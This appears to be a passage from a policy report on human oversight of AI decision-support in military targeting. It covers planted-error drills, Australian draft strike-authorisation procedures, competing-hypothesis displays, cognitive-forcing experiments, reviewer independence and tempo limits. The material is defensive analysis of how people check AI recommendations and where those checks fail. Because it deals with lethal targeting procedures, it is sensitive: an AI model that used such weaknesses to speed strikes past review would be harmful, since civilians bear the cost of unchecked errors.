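The corps does monitor accuracy. A contractor continuously tests the algorithms, and when a change in the weather made one less accurate, soldiers noticed and asked the developers to improve it. Operators have also switched algorithms off when their accuracy fell. These cases show that crews can detect a general decline, which is easier to see because it affects many images, but they don't show how often crews catch one wrong target among hundreds of good ones. The Air Force's DASH trials leave a similar gap, because their published figures measure the quality of the plans and not the officers' ability to reject bad ones.

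Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds (20 × 60 × 60 / 1,000). Since dismissals already count as decisions, the corps could plant errors in the simulated stage and record how many errors and how many valid targets the cell dismissed. It could then raise the pace in steps from 100 decisions an hour to 1,000 and see when the cell starts to catch a smaller share of the errors.

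The organisers should remove the planted errors before anyone fires live rounds. They should also run the drill on equipment that cannot send data to real units, to avoid a repeat of the false alarm of November 1979. If the Army found a method that worked, it could spread it widely. CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has decided to make Maven a programme of record, which normally brings a regular place in the budget.

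### Time, distrust and predictability

Planting errors in an exercise that is happening anyway takes little of the time commanders may want for other training. If one recommendation in 50 contains a planted error, the crew spends 2 per cent of its time reviewing those recommendations, plus the time for debriefing. A separate exercise takes longer, and a headquarters at war could reasonably postpone it, but a crew that has never done a drill enters the war without knowing what share of the machine's errors it catches.

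The risk of distrust is more serious, because a Patriot crew that had become too suspicious might hesitate during a real missile attack. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust in the aid fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and never quite reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. But the students who had seen the early failure checked more without taking significantly longer. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, distrust of the alarm did not spread to the diagnoses, though an older study they cite found that it did spread between functions.

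The evidence is incomplete, because neither experiment reports how often students rejected correct advice. The bursts of frequent targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried also increased false alarms. The objection is therefore a good reason to count wrongful rejections in every drill, but not to avoid drills. The debrief can also limit the damage by telling the crew which errors were planted and how accurate the software was on everything else. Otherwise, they may blame the software for the planted errors.

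Drills can become predictable. At the airport, the share of fakes that screeners found rose over the four years to around 90 per cent, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. As the scores bunched near the top, the number of fakes needed to reach a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent.

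They also warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no fake. They therefore recommend keeping the covert tests, which use real objects and can also test bag searches and pat-downs.

In a military version of the covert test, the organiser would put the error into the exercise database before the software processed it, without telling anyone in the targeting cell. The organiser could see whether an analyst, a lawyer or the commander stopped the simulated strike, and what evidence they used. Commanders should take part as well as their staff, because a drill that tested only analysts could not reveal the kind of waiver that senior officers reportedly gave in the Minab case.

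## Written checks on the facts behind a recommendation

A drill can show that a crew misses outdated records, but somebody still has to check the record of each real target. A written procedure assigns that check to a particular person and specifies what to check, when, and what to write down. Australia's defence department published principles for military AI in March 2026, but its published doctrine does not yet specify what a commander must do before acting on an AI recommendation. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, offers five short and unusually concrete draft procedures for AI-assisted strikes that units can try in the meantime.

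It opens with a scenario in which a commander receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 a.m. from software supplied by a partner country, with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, whom she has never met, have spent 16 hours studying activity around the target. She has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. She asks him whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, makes up a question for the partner's staff, and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but she has had to improvise the procedure.

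### The five draft procedures

Each unit would fill in the details, such as the exact wording, the thresholds and the rank of the second approver.

| Procedure | Who does what | What the unit records | What can stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and a flag for the data's origin. The commander acknowledges each one | A document of the unit's choice, or a signed checklist when time is short | The commander cannot authorise until she has acknowledged all four |
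| Bias flag | A named person tags the target if the data's origin is unknown, a partner provided the data, or the model has changed recently | The tag and extra documents | Nothing, though the tag can trigger a later review |
| Second pair of eyes | A second authority must approve strikes above a set threshold, for example for expected civilian harm | The second approval | The second authority can withhold approval |
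| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five questions, and the commander acknowledges them | A form of the unit's choice | The draft names no answer that stops the strike |
| After-action review | The unit reviews strikes that began with an AI recommendation | The model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any data flag | Nothing, because the strike is over |

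The legal script contains the most useful check. Its first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". The next three cover expected civilian harm, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules permit the strike, regardless of the partner's standard. The fifth is about what the commander would ask if she had ten more seconds.

Asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer, which is enough only if someone has already gathered the answers. In the scenario, the partner's staff had 16 hours to do so and could have attached a page listing the evidence and its dates. The legal officer could then spend his 30 seconds on whatever had changed since. The script also needs a rule for bad answers. If the commander would use her ten extra seconds to ask whether anyone has photographed the building this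 year, needing to ask is itself a reason to wait.

The bias flag is weaker because, as the article states, it "does not stop the strike". This makes it easier to ignore than the database warnings in the Minab case, where a senior officer at least had to approve the target. But a flag that halted every recommendation from a partner would make coalition operations very slow. As a compromise, a unit could halt only targets whose data has no known origin and just record the other flags.

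Another gap is that the after-action review covers only strikes, so a unit would learn little from the recommendations it rejected, including any it rejected wrongly. The article closes by reminding commanders that they can say no, but an officer under pressure would find it easier to refuse if the procedure listed which answers require a refusal.

### Showing more than one answer

All five procedures begin after the software has chosen a target. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is more concerned with the options the software has already removed. In a triage trap, a commander sees only one target and can only approve or reject it. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which she sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. He wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing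 hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side, though he acknowledges that one exercise proves little. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a member of the other team, who left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise. The software ranked the footage from that exit low and placed higher-confidence matches from elsewhere above it. When data from another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could do this only because the low-ranked footage was still available.

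He also proposes three checks for the people using the software. Where staffing allows, the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. The decision-maker should explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and authorisation should pause if she cannot.

The last rule gives the commander a clear reason to stop, which most of the Australian drafts lack. The second rule contradicts the call-and-response procedure, in which the commander hears the score before she decides. Talbert's sequence is better, because a score such as 0.94 can anchor her judgment and doesn't show whether the underlying record is current. The operator could read out the model's name and the data's origin first and the score last.

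In Minab, software required to list alternatives would still have needed the analyst's note or a recent image to suggest a school. If its data showed the building only as part of a naval base, it might have listed "barracks", "store" and "headquarters". *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for software that helps people weigh several hypotheses, and criticises current designs for explaining only the machine's own choice. The displays that followed the *Vincennes* shootdown were an early version of this idea, listing evidence for and against each possible identity.

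CSET's recommendations mostly cover what happens before and after a decision. Besides the training, certification and record-keeping discussed earlier, CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use the software. It also recommends that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who would report mishaps to a higher authority. These measures would not specify what to check about a particular building, but they would make someone responsible for the Australian procedures.

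### Five ways to check a recommendation

A reviewer can look at the images and reports and write down what she thinks the site is before she sees the software's label. If her answer and the label differ, she has to explain why before the file goes to the next step.

She should then check the date and origin of each important fact. The date should be when somebody last observed the site, which may be years before the last edit to the record. The software can change too, and the Australian article suggests a new legal review whenever developers update, retrain or replace the model behind a decision-support system.

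The third check is to consult a source the software did not use, much as nuclear warning officers compare satellite data with radar data. This is difficult when the software draws on as many inputs as Maven does. Rereading the original intelligence can show that the software misinterpreted it, but not that the intelligence itself was wrong. The reviewer needs a separate source to find such errors, such as a new photograph or a public website.

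Before checking a recommendation, the reviewer should write down what would disprove it. For a supposed military building, this might be a separate public entrance, a playground or a school's website. Without this list, she may find a fence, decide that it looks military and stop there. The list also gives a second reviewer specific things to look for.

Finally, one named person needs the authority to halt the strike without asking permission. A more senior commander may still overrule that person, but the procedure could require the commander to supply the missing fact as well as a signature. In Minab, officers reportedly waived a warning that a new review was needed. Such a rule would have made them produce the review, or at least admit in writing that there was none.

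The written record of a check can be short. For the Minab building, five lines would have been enough: the date of the last supporting observation, its source, the newest image, what would rule out an attack, and the name of the person who checked. Maven's new recheck function may fill in some of this automatically. Staff would still need to know which lines came from the software, because those lines would not be an independent check on the software.

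### When two checks count as one

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors. Out of 100 wrong targets, the first reviewer misses 20. If the second works independently, he misses a fifth of those 20, leaving four:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

If both reviewers read only the same stale record, the second misses the same 20 targets as the first, and the unit has spent twice the time without catching any more errors.

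Most real reviews probably fall in between. Suppose 15 of the 100 errors come from stale records that nobody could detect from the file, and each reviewer misses five of the other 85 through inattention. Each reviewer still misses 20 in total. Together they miss all 15 stale records and, on average, 0.3 of the others (5 × 5/85). A third reader of the same file would make almost no difference. But if one reviewer also had recent photographs that exposed 80 per cent of the stale records, the number missed would fall from about 15 to about three.

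A second reviewer can also lose independence by seeing what others have decided. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research on flight crews whose automated system gave wrong cues. These crews followed wrong cues more often than crews who used only a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. A second officer's review is therefore most useful if that officer writes down a judgment before learning the first officer's answer or the machine's.

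A unit can use a reliance drill to measure how independent two reviewers' checks are. If the second reviewer catches about the same share of the planted errors that the first reviewer missed as of those the first reviewer caught, the checks are close to independent. If the second reviewer catches almost none of the errors that the first missed, the unit should give him a different source before it adds a third reviewer.

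### Experiments on making people think first

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

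| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49 per cent | 8 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Correct over all meals | 42 per cent | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study cannot show whether answering first works better than a simple wait.

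Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. Judging by the averages, people using the forcing designs were correct about 67 per cent of the time when the AI was right, against 72 per cent for those who saw the advice at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing people to think makes them rely less on correct advice. On these rough figures, the designs would improve total accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In planning an air strike, wrongly approving an attack on a school is far worse than delaying one on a valid target, so forcing designs could be justified at a much lower error rate.

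People tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), although average trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly. An army can order its officers to use an unpopular screen, but officers who find it tedious may type a meaningless first answer just to see the advice.

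Later studies had mixed results. In the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's advice made people under time pressure about a third slower. At that rate, a 30-minute target review would take 40 minutes. An exploratory analysis suggests that answering first mainly helps people who rely heavily on the AI. On hard puzzles, it raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. People who relied on the AI less did about as well when they saw the advice immediately, and were faster. A headquarters could use drill results to decide which reviewers need to answer first.

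*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The five studies support putting a recent photograph beside the target's record, so that a hurried officer can compare the two in seconds instead of searching another database.

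The wording of the advice can also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or police to people in a mental health crisis. A biased algorithm that recommended an action led both groups to send police more often when the person was an African-American or Muslim man. When the same kind of algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Targeting software could likewise report "vehicles present, last image nine days old" and leave the recommendation to a person.

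There is less evidence that it helps to ask what would disprove a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that people rely less on AI when they must consider why it might be wrong. But that work appears to be the meal experiment, which did not test this. Training people to question their own thinking has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors in test cases, and another study in which it did not help medical students. Asking what would disprove a recommendation is quick enough to use in planned targeting anyway, but an army should not assume that it works.

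### An enemy that will not wait

An enemy may act before a unit has finished its checks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a force with a person at the decision step can only work at human speed, while an enemy that leaves the decision to machines may be far faster. Its best evidence comes from cyber security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a defender's AI writes a fix and then waits for a human reviewer, the attack may come before the review is finished.

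The article also raises the problem that a reviewer who repeats the machine's work leaves little reason to use the machine, while one who doesn't repeat it adds little.

A person can properly check a recommendation without losing the machine's speed when checking is much easier than doing the work. Software may need to search a thousand records to find a target, while a person may need only one photograph to see that the target is a school. The problem is more serious for a system like Lavender, which flags people as suspected members of armed groups, because confirming that someone belongs to one can take almost as long as the original intelligence work. In such cases a commander has to choose between the machine's speed and a real check.

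The cyber example does not transfer easily to air strikes. A bad software repair, unlike an air strike, can usually be reversed, and the article says it is not making a general case for autonomy. Fixed buildings also don't require decisions at machine speed, so staff can check planned targets weeks before a war and look again shortly before the attack for anything new. The 90 seconds in the Australian scenario would then be enough for a final question, because most of the checking would already be done.

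War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, which is right if one person makes all the decisions in sequence. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each target, so staffing matters as much as the speed of the software. The article proposes that armed forces redesign oversight and use AI as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help, but an AI critic that uses the same database as the first program will miss the same stale records.

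Missile defence needs different treatment. Talbert accepts that some of his checks must be looser when survival depends on seconds, and Patriot's history shows the value of setting narrow limits in advance. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive button press, but it is too short for anyone to open a file, so armed forces should not treat it as enough for a planned target.

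When reviewers fall behind, commanders can slow the tempo. Suppose software proposes 12 targets an hour and six reviewers each need 40 minutes to check one. Together they can check nine an hour, so after eight hours 24 targets are waiting. The reviewers could keep up by cutting each check to 30 minutes without anyone formally approving the change. A written rule could prevent this by pausing new nominations when the queue reaches a set length, until more reviewers arrive or the queue shrinks. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) similarly advises teams to plan when people can intervene and to watch for signs that they are trading accuracy for speed.

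These replies do not cover every case. A launcher may appear for ten minutes beside an apartment block that nobody has studied. Checking the facts first could give it time to escape and fire, but striking without a check could kill the residents. No procedure removes that risk, but commanders can decide beforehand how much uncertainty they will accept for each kind of target. The Australian article suggests a matrix for this, with five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI. It leaves all 45 cells blank for the defence department to fill in.

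### What military units have tested

No published trial appears to have tested the Australian procedures, Talbert's checks or a requirement to show competing hypotheses in a military unit. According to Talbert, when American forces strike unplanned targets, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike, but the fact that this separation is common doesn't show that it catches errors. Neerincx and colleagues based their guidelines on a review of research and two expert workshops. The test that Kahn and colleagues gave to West Point cadets cannot show whether answering before seeing the advice helped, because everyone did so.

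The closest evidence is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, which used realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, also found that people may give a system's data little weight.

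These results complicate the case for forcing designs, because a procedure that encourages doubt may lead people who already distrust the software to reject even more good advice. The results do not show that the officers who described rapid approvals of Lavender's targets were wrong, because these experiments, like the earlier ones, lacked the pressures of a real campaign. Accepting more recommendations is also an improvement only if the additional ones are correct.

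A useful trial would randomly assign targeting cells in an exercise to their usual procedure or a written check, and plant the same errors in both groups' files. If cells caught 60 per cent of errors with the usual procedure and 80 per cent with the written check, the trial would need about 80 independent errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With the same share of planted errors and the same review time as the earlier drill calculation, ten reviewers in each group would need four ten-hour days. The organisers should count wrongful rejections and time every review, so that commanders know how long the check takes before they have to decide whether to waive it.
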